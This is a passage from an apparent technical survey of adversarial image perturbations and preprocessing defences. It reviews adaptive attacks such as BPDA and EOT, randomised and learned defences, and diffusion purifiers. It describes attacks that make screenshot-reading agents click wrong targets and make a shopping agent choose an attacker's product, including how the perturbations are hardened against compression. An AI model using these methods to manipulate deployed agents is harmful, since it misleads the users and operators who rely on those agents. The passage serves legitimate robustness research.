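In the linear model, the attacker changes each input by ε in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's weight. If the victim's weights are all the same size and a fraction a of them have the same sign as the surrogate's, the perturbation changes the victim's output by 2a − 1 times as much as it would if all the signs matched. When 60% match, the change is a fifth as large. Resizing or shifting the image creates a similar mismatch on the attacker's own model, because each input change is then multiplied by a different weight.

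*MissClick* measured both kinds of mismatch on its two screenshot-reading models, which write the coordinates of a click as digits. To cause a wrong click, the attack needs a smooth version of each coordinate. It computes

c̃ = Σⱼ aⱼ Σᵥ v · pⱼ(v),

where pⱼ(v) is the model's probability for digit v at position j, and aⱼ is the place value (100, 10 or 1 in a three-digit coordinate). It then pushes the resulting click as far as possible from the correct one. To cause a click on a chosen target, the attack instead raises the probability of each digit of the target's coordinates, with the most weight on the highest place. Matching the average digit wouldn't be enough, because probabilities split between 1 and 9 can average 5 without 5 ever being the most likely digit.

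The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. In the last row, the attacker computed the perturbation on the other of the two models, and the defender did not process the input.

| Condition | OS-Atlas, wrong click | OS-Atlas, chosen target | UGround, wrong click | UGround, chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no processing | 75.1 | 44.9 | 72.9 | 62.7 |
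| JPEG, quality 75 | 19.6 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 20.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| perturbation from the other model | 38.6 | 8.7 | 17.0 | 3.4 |

On UGround, light compression or blur weakened the attack about as much as changing the model did, and on OS-Atlas it weakened the attack more than changing the model did. JPEG compression probably caused some of the wrong clicks itself, since it lowers OS-Atlas's accuracy even without an attack.

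An attack's success on the surrogate model poorly predicted how well it transferred. On UGround, MissClick succeeded on 72.9% of tasks, compared with 42.2% for an older attack that only pushes the model's internal representation of the screenshot away from the original. When perturbations built on UGround were applied to OS-Atlas, the older attack succeeded on 54.7% of tasks and MissClick on 38.6%. For perturbations transferred from OS-Atlas to UGround, MissClick succeeded on 17.0% and the older attack on 14.2%.

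### Early results with compression, quilting and resizing

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2018) tested five transformations on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Three were simple: JPEG compression at quality 75, reduction to 3-bit colour, and averaging the model's predictions over 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size.

The fourth, total variation minimisation, keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the rest. It looks for the image z that minimises

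‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where M marks the pixels it kept, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and TV(z) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The fifth, image quilting, replaces each small patch of the image with a similar one from a library of a million patches taken from clean photographs. The output then contains no pixels that the attacker touched, although the attacker can still influence which patches the defence selects.

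The attacker knew the network but not the transformation. The unchanged network correctly classified 40% to 60% of the attacked images after random cropping, and 30% to 40% after total variation minimisation or quilting. The maximum was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images. Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting seriously damaged clean images.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly when the perturbation's length averaged 6% of the image's. In the first row, the attacker used the original network as a surrogate. In the other rows, the attacker had the retrained network but still didn't know about the transformation.

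| Defence and network attacked | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quilting, original network | 70.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| quilting, retrained network | 69.7 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| total variation minimisation, retrained network | 66.3 | 31.4 | 41.0 | 44.7 | 48.4 |
| random crops, retrained network | 65.4 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 41.1 |

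Quilting looks almost perfect against perturbations computed on the original network. Quilting's accuracy falls by 26 to 34 points when the attacker has the matching network, so much of the apparent protection came from the mismatch between networks. The two quilting rows also show how much a "black-box" result depends on the tester's choice of surrogate.

Random resizing and padding had a similar early success, taking second place among the defences in a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference when combined with an adversarially trained network. Guo and colleagues argued that the strongest transformations would be random and hard to differentiate, because an attacker would then have to fool a distribution of images without a usable gradient. In response, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked total variation minimisation and quilting by combining EOT,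 which averages over the randomness, with BPDA, which replaces the missing gradient.

### Optimising over random transformations

An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can still prepare for several. As in the face-recognition attack described earlier, the attacker optimises one perturbation using the average loss over preprocessing steps drawn at random from a list of plausible ones, such as compression, resizing or blur. The perturbation then has a good chance of surviving any step that resembles one on the list.

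This preparation weakens the perturbation. Suppose that, in the linear model, each of ten transformations applies an unrelated pattern of equal-sized weights to the attacker's changes. The attacker's best compromise is to change each input according to the sign of its summed weights, which achieves about a quarter of the full shift under each transformation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is still about 95 times the typical effect of random noise. Real transformations overlap a good deal, so the loss of strength should be smaller in practice, but hardened perturbations should still need larger perturbation budgets.

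Input diversity is the most common form of this method in transfer attacks. The attacker, with probability p at each step, randomly resizes the image and pads it back to its original size before computing the gradient. Random resizing and padding had earlier placed in the contest as a defence, and it became a standard part of attacks.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that input diversity makes attacks transfer better from some surrogates and worse from others. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using a momentum version of BIM with a budget of 16/255, then averaged the success rate over four victim models. Applying input diversity at every step raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained.

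Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing always turns the gradient somewhat away from the best direction for the original image. With an ordinary network, averaging over random sizes more than makes up for this by cancelling noise in the gradient. Adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients, so there is little noise to cancel. Jiang and Chen treat this as a candidate explanation, and their simplified theory doesn't describe the measured gradients well. The effect also nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where it was at most 1.5 points.

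A tester who uses an adversarially trained surrogate and leaves input diversity on will therefore tend to underestimate the attack and overrate the defence. However, the victim models in this experiment did no preprocessing. Input diversity might still help with such a surrogate if the victim resizes its inputs, so a careful test would try the attack with and without it.

### Learning to remove transferred perturbations

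A defender can also train a defence on the kinds of perturbation that transfer attackers are likely to use. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the perturbation in an image and subtract it before classification. During training, it generates attacks on ten families of classifier and keeps switching between them, favouring models that differ from the previous one and have been used less often.

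Training on a variety of attacks made a difference. A version trained only on attacks against ResNet-34 did 7.2 points worse, on average, when the attacks came from another network, ShuffleNet, while the full version did 1.7 points worse. Both figures are for Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet that Liu and colleagues reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

The table gives the percentage of Mini-ImageNet images classified correctly under VNIM, an iterative attack designed to transfer well, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker computed the perturbations on ShuffleNet, then on a separately trained copy of both the classifier and the defence, and finally on the defended system itself.

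| Defence | Clean | ShuffleNet | Trained copy | Defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| adversarial training only | 58.4 | 55.6 | 29.0 | 16.3 |
| total variation minimisation | 66.2 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 7.4 |
| pixel deflection | 67.3 | 59.8 | 33.7 | 0.8 |
| MAPE | 74.9 | 69.9 | 51.3 | 2.3 |

Pixel deflection moves some pixel values to other places and then smooths the image. Liu and colleagues combined every rival defence with adversarial training, so the rows for total variation minimisation and pixel deflection don't show what those transformations achieve alone.

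MAPE comes closest to a defence matched to a given attack, and it performs well against transferred perturbations with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Its performance depends on its training attacks resembling the real ones. VNIM perturbations made with a vision transformer as the surrogate were much weaker than those made with ShuffleNet, leaving the undefended classifier with 26.8% accuracy. MAPE still reached only 64.3% against them, compared with 69.9% against the ShuffleNet perturbations, probably because all its training attacks came from convolutional networks. MAPE gives almost no protection against an attacker who has the defended system.

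### A shopping agent under hardened attack

The largest gap between a diffusion purifier and the simple transformations comes from the shopping-agent experiment by Lin and colleagues. Their agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. It receives a product request and a 960-by-540-pixel page showing five product cards, and it picks one card. The attacker alters the photo on one of the wrong cards to make the agent pick that card. The attacker knows the model but not the defence, and can change every value in the photo by up to 64/255. Such changes are visible, but two annotators recognised the products in the altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones.

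To imitate the processing on a website, Lin and colleagues halved the photo's size, compressed it with JPEG at quality 75 and enlarged it again. They first tried five perturbations made of broad, smooth patterns, which JPEG preserves better than fine detail. At least one of these fooled the undefended agent on 41 of 60 pages before the web processing, but on only 2 after it. Three further perturbations, optimised over random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, succeeded on 37 pages before the processing and 31 after it. Every perturbation had the same budget, so the difference must come from optimising over these random changes.

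The next table gives the percentage of correct choices. DC (Divide-and-Conquer) is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the regions the agent's model responds to most strongly. The purifier in the last row uses one noise level for the whole page.

| Defence | Clean cost, points | Hardened attack | After web processing | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 | 8.3 |
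| 3-bit colour | 3.0 | 40.0 | 66.7 | – |
| Gaussian noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8 | 65.8 | – |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 | – | 12.1 |
| DC, 4 steps | 3.0 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| DC, 200 steps | 3.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | – |
| DC, 4 steps, more noise | 5.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 50.8 |

On 60 pages, four-step DC scores 45 points higher than the best simple transformation (95% interval 31 to 56) and lowers the clean score by about 3 points. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to the choice of pages. On 273 further pages, four-step DC scored 83.2% against the worst of all eight perturbations, and the simple transformation scored 44.0%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their scores against the hardened attack were 78.3% and 28.3%.

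The attacker prepared for compression, noise and blur but not for diffusion purification. This may make the comparison unfair, but another result suggests it isn't the main reason for the gap. When Lin and colleagues added APGD, a strong general-purpose version of PGD, to the set of attacks, the best simple transformation fell to about 17%, while four-step DC still scored 86.7%.

Stronger simple transformations didn't close the gap either. JPEG at quality 10 reached 68.3% accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, and no setting of colour rounding or Gaussian noise exceeded 48.3%. As in earlier experiments, recovery was best within a limited range of settings, in this case the purifier's noise level. With one fixed level for the whole page, accuracy was 51.7% at level 0.1, 88.3% at 0.3 and 83.3% at 0.4, where clean accuracy had fallen by 15.5 points.

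#### When the attacker knows the defence

The last column of the table shows how much each result depended on the attacker not knowing the defence. Here the attacker optimised a new perturbation for each page through the defence, using 60 steps. Each score counts the worst result over the new and earlier perturbations. Four-step DC fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, and JPEG at quality 60 fell from 40.0% to 8.3%.

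The 57.5% is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Lin and colleagues checked this by running the attack for 180 steps, with a restart, on 20 pages. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points with four-step DC and by 15 points with the fixed noise level, so the attack on the fixed level hadn't finished after 60 steps. They don't report this check for the noisier version of DC, so its 80.8% is less certain than the other figures.

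#### JPEG quality and the attacker's range

Lin and colleagues also tested fainter perturbations, with a budget of 8/255, on TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the text in them. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 126 images. The first set of attacks includes a perturbation hardened on JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. The second set adds one hardened on qualities from 10 to 95.

| JPEG quality used as the defence | Hardened on 60–95 | With 10–95 added | Drop |
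|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 0.8 |

Each score is the worst result across all attacks in the set, so adding an attack cannot raise it. The score drops by a large amount only at the quality settings that the first attacker neglected. An operator can gain some protection by choosing an unusual setting, but loses part of it once attackers cover that setting too.

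Lin and colleagues also computed the share of JPEG's frequency coefficients that still round to their original level after the attack. Its rank correlation with the agent's accuracy was 0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on the shopping pages, so rounding away the perturbation accounts for only part of JPEG's effect.

Studies of agents have reached very different conclusions about JPEG, mostly, it seems, because they used different attacks. In *MissClick*, JPEG at quality 75 cut the targeted success rate on UGround from 62.7% to 3.8%. Lin and colleagues report that PRAC, an earlier attack on agents that shop from web pages, succeeded against Qwen3-VL 93.3% of the time without a defence and 21.6% with JPEG at the same quality. Optimising PRAC through the compression raised its success rate back to 53.3%.

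Lin and colleagues ran PRAC's attack on their own pages with a budget of 8/255, and the JPEG and blur defences from the PRAC study kept 95.0% to 96.7% of choices correct. Against the hardened perturbations with a budget of 64/255, the same defences kept 28.3% to 31.7% correct. The two tests differed in both budget and hardening, so they don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

#### Estimating the noise level from the image

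Some purifiers adjust the location or amount of added noise for each image, which should in principle spare clean content. This did not help on the shopping pages. Removing DC's mask, so that no region received extra noise, changed accuracy under attack by 3.3 points, within the margin of error. On the larger set of pages, the difference was 1.6 points.

SSNI, which estimates a separate noise level for each part of the image, scored 56.7%, while a single fixed level with the same clean accuracy scored 75.0%. The estimator failed because it did not distinguish a broad, smooth perturbation from ordinary content. Its estimate was only about 1% higher on the attacked photos than on clean ones.

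These results are for visible perturbations. On TextVQA, with the fainter budget of 8/255, SSNI kept 84.7% accuracy and four-step DC 87.6%, while the undefended agent kept 22.8%. An estimated noise level may therefore work well enough for the faint perturbations it was designed for.

#### Small text and full-size images

Many diffusion models accept only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so existing purifiers often shrink the input first. On TextVQA, shrinking lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points because the agent could no longer read small text. Cutting the image into overlapping tiles and purifying each at full size lowered it by only 4.0 points. On the shopping pages, the drop was 16.5 points with shrinking and 3.0 with tiling.

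The loss in accuracy also depends on how the agent combines several random purifications. On TextVQA, four-step DC lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when the agent took the most common answer from 20 runs, and by 10.8 points when Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of four runs. Each run took 1.41 seconds, so 20 runs on one image take about 28 seconds. The 200-step version took 63.7 seconds per run and was no more accurate than the four-step version when each was averaged over four runs.

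Attackers target the parts of a page that matter to the agent, so purifying only the less important parts to preserve clean accuracy would leave those targets unprotected. In TextVQA photographs, perturbing only the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images, while perturbing an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21 images, though with fewer attempts per image. Purifying only the product photos on the shopping pages reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying whole pages.

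### When the filter comes last

When people perturb their own photos to protect them, the attacker is the one who applies preprocessing. DreamBooth fine-tunes an image generator on a few photos of a person so that it can produce new pictures with the same face. Anti-DreamBooth and its successors protect the photos with a perturbation that disrupts this fine-tuning. The person has to publish the protected photos first, so anyone who wants to copy the face can try a filter, check the result and switch to another if it fails.

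Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tested four of these protections with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. One of their filters needs no machine learning. It applies bilateral filtering, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour, then guided filtering, which restores edges from the original photo. The other results below are for DiffPure, a diffusion purifier.

For each setting, the table covers 30 generated portraits of one person. "No face" is the percentage of portraits in which a detector found no face. Similarity compares generated faces with real photos of the person, and a higher value means a closer likeness.

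| Protection | Filter | No face | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 13 | 0.44 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | none | 90 | 0.19 |
| | bilateral and guided | 30 | 0.31 |
| | DiffPure | 30 | 0.50 |
| SimAC | none | 100 | – |
| | bilateral and guided | 13 | 0.45 |
| | DiffPure | 23 | 0.48 |
| DisDiff | none | 87 | 0.21 |
| | bilateral and guided | 17 | 0.47 |
| | DiffPure | 23 | 0.45 |

SimAC, DisDiff and Anti-DreamBooth all work well on unfiltered photos. After filtering, the results for SimAC and DisDiff were indistinguishable from those for unprotected photos in a sample of 30 portraits. Anti-DreamBooth still had some effect after the simple filter, but DiffPure restored the likeness. DiffPure took 4.33 seconds per photo at its default setting, so the processing time would deter few people. These results are for one person, although Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for SimAC with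 a second person.

Someone protecting a photo could optimise the perturbation over many possible filters, as the web-hardened attacks do, but couldn't change it once others had copied the photo. Only the fourth protection, HF-ADB, was designed to resist filtering, by concentrating stronger changes in fine detail. Its noise tended to persist after purification, but it gave no real protection even on unfiltered photos, where a face was missing from 13% of portraits and the similarity was 0.45. Chen and colleagues also combined HF-ADB with SimAC on the second person. Before purification, the detector found no face in 87% of the generated images, but after DiffPure it found a face in every one.

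## Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows the defence can include it when computing the attack. This is the main objection to the matching rules so far, which treat attacks such as FGSM or Carlini-Wagner as fixed and pick a filter to counter each one. If f is the classifier and g the preprocessing, PGD against f(x) and PGD against f(g(x)) have the same name but produce different perturbations. For example, the median filter's success was against sparse perturbations that the attacker computed without the filter in place.

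The operator also has to choose a transformation first, and the attacker can then look for a perturbation that survives it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that the attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that none does. A rule for matching defences to attacks could still hold if some transformations were impossible to attack through, and researchers thought for a while that random or non-differentiable ones might be.

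### Computing gradients through a filter

A gradient attack needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel, and many transformations seem to hide this. With 4-bit colour, a slight change to a pixel usually has no effect because the value still rounds to the same level, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. BPDA gets around the problem by running the real transformation when it computes the model's output, then treating it as a smooth function when it works backwards to the gradient. If the transformation returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing:

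∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In BPDA, the attacker filters the image, computes an ordinary gradient at the filtered version and applies the step to the unfiltered one. For a filter that reduces colour to 4 bits, this step is right on average, because rounding leaves the average shift in pixel values unchanged. Individual steps are inexact, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack that uses true gradients.

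The stand-in must replace the transformation only in the backward pass. When *Obfuscated Gradients* used it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. This probably explains a result in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks* (Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer, 2018), which used averaging filters as a stand-in for JPEG when optimising targeted perturbations of up to 16/255. These perturbations succeeded on 20.5% of images at JPEG quality 80 and 0.3% at quality 50, almost the same rates as perturbations that ignored JPEG. *Obfuscated Gradients* broke JPEG with a cruder stand-in, the identity function, because it kept the real compression in the forward pass. The 0.3% success rate is therefore weak evidence that JPEG at quality 50 stops targeted attacks.

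For random transformations, the attacker uses EOT to follow the average gradient over many draws t₁, …, tₙ:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

An attacker can attack a randomised defence by sampling its transformations, without covering all of them. Random resizing to between 299 and 330 pixels, inside a frame of 331, allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. *Obfuscated Gradients* sampled new combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of about 8/255, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. The defence's designers had thought an attack over so many combinations would be computationally impossible, and their strongest test, which optimised over a small fixed set, left 32.8% accuracy.

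The same two methods defeated all five transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested. *Obfuscated Gradients* used EOT alone against random crops, BPDA alone against JPEG and colour rounding, and both together against the other two. Accuracy with the strongest of these defences fell from above 60% to 0% under the smallest perturbation budget in the original study. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives that budget as 0.05 in its text and 0.005 in its summary table, so it isn't clear how faint the perturbations were.

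The paper's title refers to defences that remove or scramble the gradient an attacker would follow but leave the adversarial examples in place. Seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference worked this way. The new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The broken defences included PixelDefend, an early purifier built on a generative model, whose accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

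### A ranking that reversed

One response was to add much more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which draws transformations from a large pool and applies them in random order at random strengths. They attacked it with EOT and BPDA and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that the original test had approximated the gradients badly. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The last column is for a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, which have exact gradients.

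| Attacker's gradients | Full BaRT | Differentiable only |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| learned stand-ins, as in the original test | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| every transformation treated as changing nothing | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| exact where they exist, learned stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| exact throughout | – | 26.1 |

The original test used small neural networks, each trained to imitate one transformation, but these did worse than the simplest possible substitute. Each output pixel can depend only on inputs within about 11 pixels, so a network can't imitate a crop that moves pixels much further. Errors also build up along the chain, because each network was trained on untouched images but receives partly transformed ones during the attack.

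Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best random defence they could. To maximise robust accuracy, they used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly the defence applied each of 33 transformations. On Imagenette, the tuned defence had 89.0% accuracy on clean images, 70.8% against the standard EOT attack and 6.3% against a stronger attack they designed themselves.

The stronger attack mainly reduces the noise in the gradient. After T steps, the error of this kind of search shrinks roughly as 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures how much gradients vary between draws. When σ is large, halving the error takes about four times as many steps. The standard attack averages the losses from each draw, while the new one averages the classifier's raw scores over the draws and computes a single loss, which gives steadier gradients. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through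 the network's shortcut connections, and it uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Accuracy fell only to 23% with the new momentum method but the old loss, and to 51% with the new loss and gradients but no momentum.

Two adversarially trained networks kept 37.1% and 33.2% accuracy on Imagenette. The random defence scored more than 30 points above them under the standard attack but about 27 to 31 points below them under the stronger one, so relying on the standard attack would have given the wrong ranking. On CIFAR-10, the random defence ranked lower under both attacks. It kept 33.8% under the standard attack and 29.9% under the stronger one, while adversarially trained networks kept 45.3% and 46.9%.

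A weak attack therefore favours the defence whose gradients are hardest to estimate, which may not be the most robust one. Testing every candidate with the same attack code is fair when the attacker is unaware of the defences, but an adaptive comparison requires tuning the attack separately for each one.

### What a convincing test involves

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using only techniques others had published. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

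The successful attacks in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. The paper recommends attacking the whole defence at once, including any preprocessing, and adding complexity only when the simple version fails. A higher value of the attacker's loss should mean a more successful attack; otherwise even a perfect optimiser can miss adversarial examples that exist. If gradients remain unhelpful, a query attack may work better, although it uses less information.

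That last situation is also a warning sign. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five results that suggest a defence is only hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model beat attacks with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

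Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones, showed one of these signs. With adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against perturbations transferred from another model. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than that of adversarial training without the encoding. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still have hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

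When a defence is tested against several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends keeping the worst result for each image and averaging those. Suppose one attack succeeds only on the first half of the test images and another only on the second half. Each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves 0%.

Counting attack successes carelessly can also make a random defence look weaker than it is. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that such a defence should be tested on its average prediction over many random draws, and that researchers often declared an attack successful after only 10 to 30 draws. In the Imagenette tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, was 85.5% when averaged over repeated runs, but 77.3% when any single misclassification during the attack counted as a success. The right count depends on the system. A login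 check that allows unlimited attempts fails if one attempt succeeds, so the stricter count describes it better.

### Robustness and tolerance of the transformation

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, offer a general argument against random preprocessing that would apply even to defences nobody has broken yet. They first repeated earlier attacks with only one random draw per step. Against random crops, cutting the gradient computations per image from 30,000 to 1,000 lowered the success rate only from 100% to 99.0%. Against random resizing, the success rate stayed at 100% with 200 computations instead of 30,000. An ordinary attack uses a new random draw at each step, so it already averages over the randomness across steps. Averaging within each step clearly helped only when there was much more noise. With Gaussian noise of standard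 deviation 0.5, half the full colour scale, ten draws at each of 100 steps reached 40.3% targeted success, compared with 34.8% for one draw at each of 1,000 steps.

A defence therefore needs a lot of randomness, but strong random transformations make the classifier less accurate, so the operator has to fine-tune it on transformed images until it classifies them accurately. If a classifier makes the same prediction with and without the transformation on every input, though, the transformation can't stop any attack. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning that makes such a defence usable also removes its protection. In their Imagenette experiment with up to six BaRT transformations, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

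A good defence needs a classifier that keeps its answer when a clean image is transformed but changes it when an attacked image is. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the classifier was far more sensitive to disturbances at adversarial images than at the originals, but their adversarial images came from an attacker who ignored the defence. An adaptive attacker looks for images that the classifier still gets wrong after the transformation, so the difference in sensitivity protects the operator only if no such images exist within the attacker's budget.

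Gao and colleagues also prove the trade-off for a simple case in which each input is a single number. The two classes have averages of −1 and +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier labels each input by its sign. The defence adds noise with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to account for the noise's average, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining effect of the noise. The attacker can move an input by 1.

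Their measure of robustness is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last three columns of the table instead give the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, calculated from the same formulas for three budgets. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Clean | Stay correct, budget 1 | All inputs, budget 0.5 | All inputs, budget 1 | All inputs, budget 1.5 |
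|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 30.9 |
| noise | 71.1 | 70.4 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 39.1 |
| noise, retrained | 76.0 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 50.0 | 36.2 |
| noise, retrained, vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 30.9 |

By the paper's measure, the noise raises robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%, and retraining and voting remove the gain. But with a budget of 1, the classifier gets exactly half of all inputs right under attack in every row. The measured robustness rises because the measure counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack, and the noise reduces their number. With a budget of 0.5, retraining and voting increase the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack. They reduce that share only when the budget is above 1. The proof therefore holds for this measure, but it doesn't establish that tolerance lowers robust accuracy in the usual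 sense.

The experiments have a similar weakness. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, before and after fine-tuning the classifier on noisy images.

| Noise | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
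| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

Attacks do succeed more often after fine-tuning. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a classifier with 10% to 15% accuracy is close to guessing, and an attacker can't control the output of a classifier that hardly responds to the image. No operator would give up the fine-tuned version to get that protection back. The fine-tuned classifiers also resist attacks much better than the BaRT ones did. This suggests that training on noise does more to a network than retraining does in the one-number example, where it only moves a threshold. Gao and colleagues exempt randomized smoothing, which trains on noise and can certify its answers, from their argument. The argument is most convincing for defences that protect a classifier only by making it less accurate.

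### Secrecy

If a defence fails once attackers know how it works, an operator could try to keep it secret. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes hiding the transformation behind obfuscated logic and a secret key, so that an attacker who has the rest of the model cannot inspect or query the transformation.

Keeping a defence secret helps only if the attacker can't guess it or prepare for every likely option. Addad and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks, using a perturbation budget of 4/255, on a classifier that might or might not have a 3-by-3 averaging filter in front of it. Perturbations optimised through the filter succeeded on 95.4% of images when the filter was there but only 3.2% when it wasn't. When they instead optimised one perturbation against the sum of the losses for both cases, it succeeded 98.4% of the time with the filter and 99.9% without it.

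Covering more possibilities takes more of the attacker's budget, so a secret protects better when it has more possible values. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that common preprocessing choices are few enough for attackers to approximate them. Quilting might do better, because a private library of a million patches would be much harder to guess than a JPEG setting. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that quilting's inventors think it may be stronger when the attacker doesn't know the exact process.

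The malware paper proposes encrypting a file's bytes with AES, a standard cipher, before the detector reads them, so the defence depends on a true cryptographic secret, the key. The detector learns from encrypted data, so replacing a leaked key would probably mean retraining it and losing much of the convenience of preprocessing. The method is also poorly suited to photographs, because changing one pixel by a single level scrambles the whole 16-byte block that contains it.

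### Training with the defence in place

Another option is to train the system against adaptive attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues did this with their random defence, using their own stronger attack. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still lower than for networks with ordinary adversarial training and no transformations. On Imagenette it rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%. They could run only 50 attack steps per training image, but the attack needs more than a thousand to reach full strength, so the network learned from perturbations that were too weak.

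Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in other work. Many papers combine a new defence with adversarial training on the assumption that their benefits will add up, but the combination is often less robust than adversarial training alone. If the defence hides its gradients, the attack used in training can't find good adversarial examples, so the model never learns to resist them.

An operator who can't retrain the classifier could train the preprocessor instead. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that an adaptive attacker can make a learned preprocessor increase the harmful noise in an attacked image. The paper proposes training the preprocessor on attacks against the complete system while leaving the classifier fixed. MAPE, the learned defence from the previous section, was trained only on attacks designed without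 regard to it, which may partly explain why it failed against an attacker who had access to the whole system.

### Who can mount an adaptive attack

Operators can also argue that few real attackers have the access, queries or skill these tests assume. *Obfuscated Gradients* holds that a serious test should at least give the attacker the model's architecture and training method and allow queries. Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing hinders a poorly informed attacker with few queries. They add that such an attacker may still be able to work out the transformation and average over it on their own computer, unless the operator keeps changing the kind of randomness.

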